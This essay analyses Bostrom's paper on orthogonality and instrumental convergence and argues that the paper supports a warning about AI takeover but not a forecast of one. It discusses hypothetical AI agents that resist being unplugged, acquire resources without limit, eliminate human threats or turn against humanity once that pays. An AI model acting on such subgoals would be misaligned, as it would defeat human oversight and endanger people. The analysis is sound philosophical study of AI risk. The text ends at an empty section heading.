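# From instrumental subgoals to control of the world in Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will"

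## What the 2012 paper argues and the terms it uses

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* is a philosophy paper about the motives of artificial agents, and an early statement of the argument that a very intelligent machine could be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless. Bostrom wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published it in May 2012. He defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would still have reasons to want some of the same things, such as their own continued existence and more resources, as means to those goals.

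Both claims concern what a superintelligence would want. Bostrom does not set out to argue that it could get what it wants against resistance. He remarks that superintelligent agents "could be extremely powerful" and treats that as a reason to care about predicting their motives. Yet the paper also describes a superintelligence that spreads through space in all directions and shapes the world to its own design, which assumes that it has already overcome any resistance.

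### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. For example, an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has only an instrumental reason to want computer chips, which help it produce digits. Bostrom introduces this agent near the start of the paper, along with one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that maximizes paperclips, to show how little a machine's motives need to resemble human ones. In the conclusion, he warns against assuming that an agent that cares only about pi would leave human interests alone.

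Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He takes an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be excellent at working out how to get what it wants. In this paper, a superintelligence is an agent whose reasoning about means and ends is far better than any human's.

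The definition does not require machinery, money or allies, so an agent with no way to act on the outside world could still be superintelligent in this sense.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If the two were plotted on a graph, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist, including an enormously intelligent one interested only in pi.

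Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent may also need some processing power before a goal can guide its decisions, which is arguably what having a goal means. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are small, and the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. It also does not cover how likely real machines are to have particular goals, although he thinks a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build in than human welfare.

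Some support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent that becomes more intelligent and so acquires more true beliefs does not thereby acquire better desires. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might even have a mind so different from ours that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

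Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make a different argument against the orthogonality thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A utility function assigns numerical scores to outcomes, and an agent tries to get the highest score it can. They point out that an agent surrounded by others could gain by rewriting its utility function, because it might then bargain better, make promises that others believe, or become a poor target for blackmail. How it rewrites its goals would depend partly on its intelligence, so goals and intelligence would not vary independently.

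This objection does limited damage to the thesis as stated, because Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible, and he had already conceded that self-modifying minds may not stay at every point on the graph. It is a stronger objection to predictions about real agents, since an agent that starts out caring only about pi may have good reason to end up caring about something else as well. An agent with the world to itself would not have that reason, because it would have nobody to bargain with.

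### The instrumental convergence thesis and its five subgoals

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, even if almost any goal is possible. The first is to look at its design, which works if the designers knew how to give it the goal they intended. The second is to look at what it inherited, which works if it is a digital copy of a human brain and keeps some of that person's motives. The third is to ask what would be useful to an agent whatever it wanted. This leads to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain subgoals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

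He names five such subgoals. For the pi agent the reasons run as follows.

- Self-preservation: the agent can usually do more for future digits if it is still there to compute them, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals as they are: if it stops caring about pi, it will stop working on pi, so by its present lights the change would be a loss.
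- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions about how to produce digits.
- Technological perfection, Bostrom's name for finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs: a faster algorithm gets more digits from the same hardware.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy can become computers, and computers produce digits.

Bostrom acknowledges that each reason can fail. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy. An agent may change its final goals on purpose so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of a goal that is too unlikely to matter to justify the resources needed to store it. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Whether a technology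 is better depends on an agent's goals, so the handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have understood their interests perfectly well.

The thesis also has two parts, which Bostrom joins with the word "implying". The first is that a subgoal would help the agent achieve its final goal, and the second is a prediction that the agent will pursue that subgoal. The prediction depends on the agent noticing the benefit and having no better use for its effort. Other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the benefit, but the subgoal's drawbacks remain and the agent will notice those too.

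Bostrom states the prediction at three strengths. In the abstract, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents "will pursue similar intermediary goals". At the opening of the second section, he writes that some subgoals are "likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent". In the thesis itself, which he sets apart from the text, he claims this only of "many intelligent agents". The thesis is the fair version to hold him to, since he labels it as such and it is the only one that explicitly allows for differences of situation. The same subgoal may call for different behaviour from an agent alone in the world than from one with ten powerful neighbours.

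### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the superintelligence a singleton when he describes what it would do with better technology. He took the term from his earlier note *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), published in a philosophy journal in 2006, where he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

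Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and an uploaded human mind that has achieved world domination. A moral code could also be a singleton if enough agents adopted and enforced it for the whole world to act in a coordinated way. A singleton can contain great variety, as a liberal state contains citizens with conflicting aims. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and said that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

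The 2012 paper uses "singleton" more narrowly. It defines a superintelligent singleton as a superintelligent agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy by itself. The earlier note refers to a power to put down threats, while the 2012 definition refers to surroundings in which no serious threat exists. Both definitions include the absence of effective resistance, so a claim about what a superintelligent singleton would do applies only if the agent has no effective opposition. Neither definition makes an AI the default singleton. If a world republic became one first, a newly built superintelligence would face the opposition that a singleton lacks.

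A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom explicitly defined the phrase in his 2014 book. In 2012 he wrote only "decisive advantage", in a passage about an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. In the 2005 note he used "decisive lead" and said that an agency with such a lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up.

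The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks, while a destroyer doesn't need to survive the attempt. Having the advantage is also different from being a singleton, since an agent might have it and never take over.

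### What Bostrom took from Omohundro

Bostrom credits the idea behind the convergent subgoals to two "pioneering" papers by Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro posted the better known one, *The Basic AI Drives*, in 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from tampering, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By drives, Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The other paper, Omohundro (2007), lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

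Omohundro's running example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, he explains that such a robot would resist being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is off. He also explains why it would become more rational over time. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. Other agents can exploit inconsistencies like this for profit, so a self-improving system would try to remove them before they were exploited.

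Bostrom keeps the underlying idea but drops the word "drive", which he thought suggests a felt urge that willpower may sometimes resist. His counterexample is filing a tax return, which is useful to people with almost any goals because it averts trouble, though nobody would ordinarily say that humans have a drive to do it. The change of vocabulary matters for the argument because a drive sounds like something that keeps pushing until it meets an obstacle, whereas an instrumental reason goes away once the subgoal stops serving the final goal. This can happen because the subgoal has come to require more resources.

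Bostrom says that his treatment also differs in "more substantial ways", but he doesn't list them. One difference concerns rationality. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to work towards full economic rationality, if this doesn't take too many resources, because others might exploit any inconsistency. Bostrom replies in effect that an agent loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs if it expects to meet no sharp bookmakers or simply refuses to bet. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes Bostrom's thesis as a refinement of Omohundro's, which seems right because his list is similar and his claim has more conditions.

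Omohundro is blunter than Bostrom about resources that already belong to somebody. In the talk he said that AIs will want space, time, energy and matter, and that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that systems would be motivated to take what others hold through "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". In his example of a chess robot, the robot breaks into computers and robs banks.

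The list is alarming, but it includes trade, and Omohundro gives no rule for when an agent would choose one method over another. Even if an agent doesn't care whom it hurts, hurting them may not be the easiest way to get resources, and a perfectly callous agent will still trade for what would be harder to steal. Omohundro also describes a world with many other parties, where defeated systems accept changes to their goals to avoid destruction and criminal ones agree to become law-abiding to stay out of prison. He compares the chess robot to a human sociopath, but observes that laws and enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm, and he recommends a similar structure for machines, along with cooperative goals. So in his account, agents can have the drives without causing harm, provided that someone is strong enough to enforce the rules.

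### From useful resources to control of the world

Even if more resources would help the pi agent, several other things must be true for that to lead to control of the world.

The agent must actually pursue what would help it (the pursuit premise), and it must not stop at a level that leaves humans safe (the scale premise). An agent that only bought a few more data centres at the market price would satisfy the convergence thesis without threatening anyone.

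The capability premise is that the agent can turn intelligence into technology and physical force on a world scale. Bostrom had raised this possibility in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), where he wrote that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful" through its intellectual superiority and the technologies it could develop. Such power does not follow from the 2012 definition of intelligence, which covers planning but not the means to carry out a plan. "Unstoppably" also implies that no one can stop the agent, which depends on how strong everyone else is as well as on what the agent can do. The no-rivals premise is that no other agent or coalition, human or artificial, can stop it.

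The conflict premise is that taking what others hold serves the agent's final goal better than trading or cooperating with them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's mathematical model, agents trade and cooperate as long as this gets them more than force would. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) goes further, concluding that misaligned goals and great abilities are not enough to make an AI steal without restraint, at least if it is somewhat patient and has a use for what humans produce.

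The conflict premise depends heavily on the premises about power and rivals. If nobody can resist, the pi agent can easily take what it wants by force and has little reason to pay for anything. If others can resist, it has to compare the expected results of fighting and cooperating. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which Bostrom cites, made this comparison the key factor in whether an AI would attack. He argued that an AI that might win but cannot be confident of it has less motive for conflict as well as less chance of success. Resources are equally useful to the agent in both cases, so their usefulness alone is not enough to conclude that it controls the world.

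## Finding the step from subgoals to control in the text

*The Superintelligent Will* has only a few sentences about power over the world, and they differ in the agents they describe and the conditions they assume. Some are about superintelligent agents in general, others are about a singleton, and the Conclusions discuss "an agent" that wants only decimals of pi. A claim that Bostrom supports well for a singleton may have no support for a machine whose operators still control its power supply, so it helps to compare the passages side by side. The numbers are the paper's section numbers.

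| Passage | Who it is about | Under what condition | What Bostrom claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Superintelligent agents in general | None stated | They "could be extremely powerful", so it is important to be able to predict what they will do |
| 2.3 | An agent in a position to become the first superintelligence | Its final goals are "fairly unbounded"; Bostrom calls this a "special case" | It would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement, since being first might bring a decisive advantage |
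| 2.4 | A superintelligent singleton | It faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition | It would have instrumental reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world |
| 2.5, on expansion | A superintelligent singleton | The same, with cheap space travel and a universe free of other intelligent life | An extremely wide range of final goals would give it the subgoal of acquiring resources without limit |
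| 2.5, near the end | Agents competing with others "of similar powers", and superintelligences unsure whether they have powerful rivals | Actual or possible competition | More resources may not be worth their cost, and strategic considerations may qualify the convergent reasons in ways not yet understood |
| Conclusions, on resources and threats | "An agent" that wants only decimals of pi | "In many situations"; for threats, also "if possible" | It would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats |
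| Footnote 21, attached to that sentence | Human beings | None stated | They "might" be potential threats and are "certainly" physical resources |
| Conclusions, on destroying humanity | The same pi agent | It expects more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating | Its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" |
| Conclusions, last sentence | Future agents intended to become superintelligent | They "might be able" to turn superintelligence into extreme power | It is dangerous to rely on instrumental reasons to keep them safe |

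### Where the no-rivals condition appears

The condition is easy to see in section 2.4, because Bostrom defines the singleton mid-sentence, before saying what it would have reason to do. In a footnote to the same passage, he lists reasons a singleton might choose not to develop a technology. For instance, if it is unsure it will remain stable, it may avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier. He adds that a singleton would not face the pressure of arms races, which is one reason technology is developed today. So he saw that rivals can add to an agent's reasons as well as remove some of them.

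In section 2.5, Bostrom introduces the condition of having no competitors as a difficulty for his own claim. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status, mates and influence, so one might expect a superintelligence with no society to compete in to settle for enough hardware to run its mind and some virtual reality. Bostrom calls this supposition "entirely unwarranted" and spends most of the section answering it, partly by discussing self-replicating space probes. He is asking whether an agent without competitors would still want more resources, not whether an agent with competitors could get them. He discusses competition only near the end.

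Bostrom's wording makes it easy to miss that his claim is about a singleton. He concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a "superintelligent singleton" to seek unlimited resources, and in the next sentence he says that "the superintelligence" would probably start colonizing space. In context, both terms plainly refer to the same agent, but the second sentence, when quoted alone, seems to be a prediction about every superintelligence.

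He then turns to agents in other circumstances, starting with "By contrast". An agent without readily available technology may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of getting them. The same may hold for one that competes with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. His last qualification applies to superintelligences "uncertain of the non-existence of other powerful superintelligent agents", so being unsure whether it has rivals is enough to change an agent's reasons. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might suspect it is in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, in which case even an apparently empty universe would not rule out other such agents.

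The qualification is also narrow because the rivals Bostrom mentions there are other superintelligences. Humans can count as "opposition" under his definition of a singleton, but he does not say whether they would be *significant* opposition. He therefore leaves out the case most readers probably have in mind, in which a single superintelligence faces a human world that wants to stop it.

In the Conclusions, Bostrom doesn't mention the no-rivals condition or use the word "singleton". He writes instead that any agent with a goal like calculating pi would have a reason, "in many situations", to acquire unlimited resources. That phrase keeps the claim from being universal, and a charitable reader can take it as shorthand for the conditions in section 2.5, but Bostrom doesn't specify which situations he means. Someone who reads the Conclusions first, as people often do, would not learn that his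 argument for unlimited acquisition was about an agent without rivals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more precise idea of which situations matter. He represents an agent's choices as a tree that ends in a finite set of possible outcomes. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and asks which branch it would be more likely to take if its goals were chosen at random. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probability distributions over outcomes.

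This often doesn't settle which branch offers more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the others equally will take the first branch, because the second would leave a 1 in 12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one of the ten will take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can't predict which branch it will take.

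Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, removes the difficulty because the agent can have whatever it wants most. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may tell us little about agents in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking more power is risky and none can hope to get all of it. This resembles Bostrom's contrast between a singleton and competing agents, although Tarsney reaches it by a different argument. It suggests that the condition Bostrom left out of the Conclusions is important to the prediction.

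Tarsney's agent doesn't yet have absolute power and may take large risks to get it, while Bostrom's singleton already faces nobody who could stop it.

### The direction of the reasoning

In sections 2.4 and 2.5, Bostrom assumes a singleton and works out its subgoals. A takeover argument has to start instead with an agent that has those subgoals, in a world where others can resist, and show how that agent becomes a singleton.

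If the pi agent is already a singleton, more computers would produce more digits and nobody can stop it from building them, so Bostrom has a reasonable case that it would keep building. If it instead runs on rented machines in a world with governments, armies and other AI systems, more computers would still be useful to it. But Bostrom doesn't explain in those two sections how it would get from the rented machines to having no effective opposition. His conclusion about unlimited acquisition can't explain this, because he derived it for an agent that already had no opposition.

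Similarly, a monopolist has a reason to raise its prices, but a firm doesn't become a monopolist that way. If it still has competitors, it will probably lose customers. Grabbing resources may likewise be sensible for an agent that nobody can resist but foolish for one that its neighbours can still shut down.

Bostrom defines a superintelligent singleton as able to set global policy by itself, so saying that it would control the world repeats the definition. We would still have to predict how it would use that control.

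Bostrom comes closest to deriving control from a subgoal in section 2.3. He suggests that an agent that improves its own thinking might become the first superintelligence and "thereby potentially obtain a decisive advantage", which would let it shape the future according to its preferences. This would support a takeover argument, but Bostrom doesn't argue for it. He doesn't say how being first would produce the advantage, how long a lead the agent would need, or what everyone else would be doing in the meantime.

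Bostrom didn't need to, because he was using the step to explain why an agent in that position would value cognitive enhancement so highly. If success might bring control of the accessible universe, even a modest chance of success could justify the effort. But a forecast of takeover depends on how large that chance is.

When Bostrom introduces the singleton in section 2.4, he refers readers to his earlier note on the subject, where he calls a singleton "a plausible outcome" of scenarios in which one agency gets a decisive technological lead. But he assumes the lead in the note, just as he assumes the singleton in the 2012 paper. He also describes a political route, in which support for a singleton grows as global coordination problems become more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophic war. And he warns that creating one by force could be damaging and risky in a world where opposing agencies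 have significant powers. The note defines a singleton and describes some ways one might arise, but it contains no argument that the first superintelligence would become one.

### Eliminating threats

Most of the convergent subgoals don't require an agent to remove anybody. The pi agent can improve its algorithms without acting against a rival, and in principle it can buy its computers. Eliminating threats is the only subgoal in the paper that gives an agent a direct reason to remove its opponents, because they may themselves be the threats.

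Bostrom introduces the subgoal of eliminating threats only in the Conclusions, and it is not one of the five he discusses in section 2. He could derive it from two of them, since threats "to itself and its goal system" correspond to self-preservation and goal-content integrity. But he doesn't discuss destroying opponents in the sections on those subgoals. The security measures he mentions in section 2.5 are backup systems and perimeter defences, which can protect an agent without harming whoever threatens it.

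An agent under threat could therefore make copies of itself, build defences, reach an agreement or become too useful to switch off. In section 2.2 Bostrom also describes agents that change their own goals so that others will trust them. In the Conclusions he doesn't compare elimination with these options, so he doesn't show that it would be the best one. He adds "if possible", but a takeover argument mainly has to show that elimination would be possible.

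The pi agent also has less reason to pursue the subgoal as it becomes more able to achieve it. A weak agent faces a serious threat from humans but can't eliminate them, while an agent that no one can oppose could eliminate them but has much less to fear. The reason to attack is likely to matter most in between, when the agent has some chance of winning and can't safely ignore its opponents. A singleton might still have some reason to eliminate people, because those who are harmless today could build a rival later. Bostrom allows for this when he writes of *potential* threats.

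This explains the odd wording of footnote 21, where humans might be threats but are certainly resources. Whether humans are threats depends on what they can do, but their bodies are made of usable matter regardless. That gives the agent only a weak reason for violence, since a human body adds little to the planet's worth of matter it already has to work on.

An agent can want power for itself without wanting others to lose theirs. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them can get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order, in Tarsney's sense, without taking power from the others. He thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. Humans and a pi agent seem to fit that description. But he leaves open when disempowering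 others would itself be a convergent instrumental goal.

### Three readings of the argument

These passages allow three readings, which differ in how much they claim.

- A conditional prediction: if a superintelligence faces no significant opposition, then for an extremely wide range of final goals it will try to expand without limit.
- A warning: nobody should assume that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal would hold back from harming human interests.
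- A forecast: a superintelligence, once somebody builds it, will probably take control of the world.

The text supports the conditional prediction and the warning. It does not support the forecast.

The conditional prediction is close to what Bostrom writes in section 2.5. A critic could attack it by arguing that many singletons would be content with limited resources. Arguing that real superintelligences will have rivals would not refute it, because it applies only to agents without rivals.

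The warning is the main message of the Conclusions. Bostrom twice writes there that "we cannot blithely assume" something reassuring, once about a superintelligence's values and once about its restraint. In the abstract he promises only to point out "some potential dangers". Such a warning can be correct even if the bad outcome is unlikely. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the pi agent would seriously harm people, it would be reckless to rule out that harm, even though it would be wrong to predict it.

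Bostrom has a good argument for the warning. He grants that somebody might set things up so that the pi agent could get the most digits by promoting human welfare. But the agent would then be cooperating because of its situation. If the situation changed and it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. This is the "sinister turn", and Bostrom doesn't claim that the situation will change in this way. The argument doesn't need a premise about rivals either. It is compatible with a world in which strong rivals keep the agent cooperative, and in that case it implies that people should worry about what happens if those rivals weaken.

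The forecast has to rely on sentences that look stronger out of context. In section 2.5 Bostrom calls colonization in all directions the "likely manifestation" of unlimited acquisition, but he means for a singleton. He says an agent would turn against humanity instantly, but only if it expected to gain by doing so. Near the end of the section, he also says that convergent reasons don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. He thinks the agent will predictably pursue the convergent values, but its specific actions may surprise everyone. Taking over the world would be one specific way of pursuing those values.

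Readers who know Bostrom's later work may read its forecast into the 2012 paper. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and sets out to test the claim he finds there, that instrumental convergence gives us reason to think "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". The 2012 paper makes no claim that strong.

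### The forecast as a numbered argument

Suppose that somebody has built the pi agent and that it is superintelligent, leaving aside whether anyone would build it. The forecast then needs something like the following argument. Each premise is followed by its status in the 2012 paper.

1. More resources and fewer threats would help the pi agent calculate more digits. (Argued.)
2. The pi agent will pursue what would help it. This is the pursuit premise. (Asserted, with a short supporting argument.)
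3. It will do so without a limit that leaves humans safe. This is the scale premise. (Argued, but conditional on the agent being a singleton with cheap access to resources.)
4. It can turn its intelligence into technology and physical power on a world scale. This is the capability premise. (Asserted as a possibility.)
5. No other agent or coalition, human or artificial, is able to stop it. This is the no-rivals premise. (Conditional in sections 2.4 and 2.5, missing from the Conclusions.)
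6. Taking what others hold serves its final goal better than dealing with them. This is the conflict premise. (Conditional.)
7. Therefore the pi agent will take control of the world at human expense.

Bostrom supports the pursuit premise by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons and act on them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this step needs more defence. He calls the two parts of the instrumental convergence thesis Goal Realization (the subgoals would help) and Goal Pursuit (agents are likely to pursue them). He objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue a subgoal just because it would help, since agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness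 and the rule of law.

Thorstad's objection is weak against the pi agent. Bostrom stipulates that this agent places final value only on decimals of pi, so it has no scruples that could compete with that goal. The pursuit premise therefore looks fairly safe for such an agent, provided that it has noticed the benefit and has no better option. The objection is stronger against the general claim about "many intelligent agents", since some of those agents will care about several things, possibly including people.

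Thorstad adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity "if successful". This is roughly the scale premise. He is right that it is much harder to show than Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a later book on superintelligence, compares convergent subgoals to refuelling, which almost every driver has to do wherever they are going. The comparison illustrates the first premise well, but not scale or conflict, because drivers stop when the tank is full and pay for the petrol.

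Bostrom does argue for the scale premise, but his argument depends on the agent having no rivals. He says a singleton would keep acquiring resources because doing so would keep getting easier. If other agents can retaliate, each new acquisition may bring a drawback that doesn't shrink with better technology, such as a greater risk of being attacked or shut down. The premise can therefore fail for an agent with rivals even if it holds for the same agent without them.

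Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would still leave the forecast incomplete, because it includes the condition "if successful". An agent could try hard to disempower humanity and still fail. Whether it would succeed depends mainly on the capability and no-rivals premises.

Bostrom says only that superintelligent agents *could* be extremely powerful and *might* be able to turn their intelligence into extreme power. He doesn't describe how the pi agent would get from good plans to factories or weapons. The possibility is enough to support the warning but not the forecast, and people who have tried to write out the full argument have added a premise about capability. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a diagram of the reasoning in the 2014 book, lists a separate premise called "Superpower" alongside the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. This premise is that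 an early superintelligence has the mental and physical means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control.

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post about a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reconstructs an argument that AI threatens human existence. Its first premise is that superintelligence is possible and "would be out of human control". The orthogonality thesis is the second premise, so the argument assumes a superintelligence's power before turning to goals. Both reconstructions confirm that the two theses of the 2012 paper don't imply a takeover by themselves.

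Bostrom relies on the no-rivals premise without ever claiming that it is true. In sections 2.4 and 2.5 he supposes that there is no significant opposition and considers what would follow. In the Conclusions he neither supposes this nor argues for it. If a real superintelligence would face opposition, everything he says about singletons could still stand, but the forecast would fail unless the opposition turned out to be too weak to matter.

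The conflict premise (premise 6) appears as the condition for the sinister turn. Bostrom doesn't estimate how often an agent would expect to do better by destroying people than by working with them. That depends heavily on how powerful the agent is and what rivals it has, so premise 6 has little support without premises 4 and 5.

A shorter version of the argument, without the last three premises, looks like this:

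> A superintelligence with almost any final goal has a reason to acquire unlimited resources.
>
> The pi agent is a superintelligence with such a goal.
>
> Therefore the pi agent will control the world's resources.

An argument is valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. This argument is invalid, because the pi agent could be in a sealed data centre whose operators notice what it is doing and cut the power. It would have had a reason to acquire the world's resources but acquired none of them. A simpler argument of the same form comes from chess. Almost any player has a reason to capture the opponent's queen, and White is a player, but it does not follow that White will capture Black's queen, because Black also gets to move.

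Replacing "superintelligence" with "superintelligent singleton" throughout makes the argument valid, or nearly so, because a singleton already has the power that the conclusion requires. But the second premise then becomes the claim that the pi agent is a singleton, which is what a sceptic would deny. The short argument is therefore either invalid or dependent on an assumption that Bostrom doesn't defend in this paper.

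### Two common misreadings

Bostrom mentions rivals repeatedly, so it is a misreading to say he ignored them. He includes their absence in his definition of a singleton, and he warns that competition between superintelligences may qualify his examples in ways nobody yet understands. Earlier in the paper he discusses agents that adjust their goals to make bargains and agents that value strategic commitments, neither of which would make sense for an agent alone in the world. He doesn't work out how an agent with rivals would behave, and he says so.

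The opposite misreading is that Bostrom proved that a superintelligence would take over. Readers have to ignore most of his qualifications to reach this conclusion. Supporters and critics can both have a motive to do so, since the stronger claim is more alarming and easier to attack. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which tries to refute Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, overstates his view in a similar but smaller way. It says he believes that intelligent systems will try to make themselves more and more intelligent in almost any circumstances, and it presents this as a consequence of the instrumental convergence thesis.

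Bostrom is more careful in the 2012 paper. He expects cognitive enhancement to be a subgoal for "many types of intelligent agent", but he also says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence. He reserves the "very high" value of enhancement for an agent that might become the first superintelligence. The objections in *Don't Fear the Reaper* may still work against the 2014 book, their main target, but they would need some adjustment to apply to the paper.

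A fairer complaint against Bostrom is that one sentence in the Conclusions is broader than his argument. He argued that a singleton would have reason to acquire unlimited resources, but in that sentence he attributed the reason to "an agent" in "many situations". If he had added that the agent faces no significant opposition, the sentence would have matched his argument, and it would have been clear that he had not shown how an agent gets into that position.

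## Checking whether a useful subgoal becomes a limitless one

More computers would help the pi agent, but the forecast also depends on the agent pursuing them (the pursuit premise) and not stopping at a safe level (the scale premise). Bostrom spends most of section 2.5 on scale and very little on pursuit. His recent critics have concentrated on whether an agent will do what would be useful to it.

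### The case for expanding without limit

Bostrom weighs the value of extra resources to a singleton against what it would take to acquire them. Their value depends on the technology available to use them. He thinks that with mature technology, space, time, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. A superintelligence could use them to run its mind faster or for longer, to create living or simulated civilizations, or to build backups and defences. These projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of resources.

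Matter around other stars is worthless to us because nobody can reach it, but Bostrom argues that a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, would change that. The singleton would only have to build and launch one successful probe, and the probe's descendants could gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe, provided that nobody else lives there. Because this would use so few of the singleton's resources, expansion could be worthwhile even if the resources it gained were only slightly useful.

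Bostrom tests this on an agent that cares only about its home planet and so seems to have no use for space. It could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. He adds that acquiring more resources would keep getting easier, so the process "might well continue indefinitely" even if each addition brought much less benefit than the one before.

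Needing fewer resources for each expansion doesn't guarantee that expansion will go on for ever if each one also yields less. Suppose the first expansion yields a thousand times the resources the singleton puts in, and each later one yields a tenth as much as the last for half the input. The ratio of yield to input drops from 1,000 to 200, 40, 8 and 1.6, and the sixth expansion uses more than it yields. For expansion to go on for ever, the input has to fall as fast as the yield. Self-replicating probes make this plausible, because each generation builds itself out of matter the singleton didn't have before.

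The probes could also endanger the singleton. A machine that can set up industry in another star system has to be fairly capable, and if a copying error changed its goals, the singleton would have created a rival. Bostrom mentions earlier that some technologies could threaten a singleton's stability, but he doesn't apply this point to the probes.

Bostrom calls acquisition "unlimited" when the agent's goal sets no limit on it. Physics still limits it, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining matter out of reach. The scale premise requires much less than unlimited acquisition, since humans would not be safe even from an agent that wanted the whole solar system and nothing beyond it.

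### Discounting and the value of distant resources

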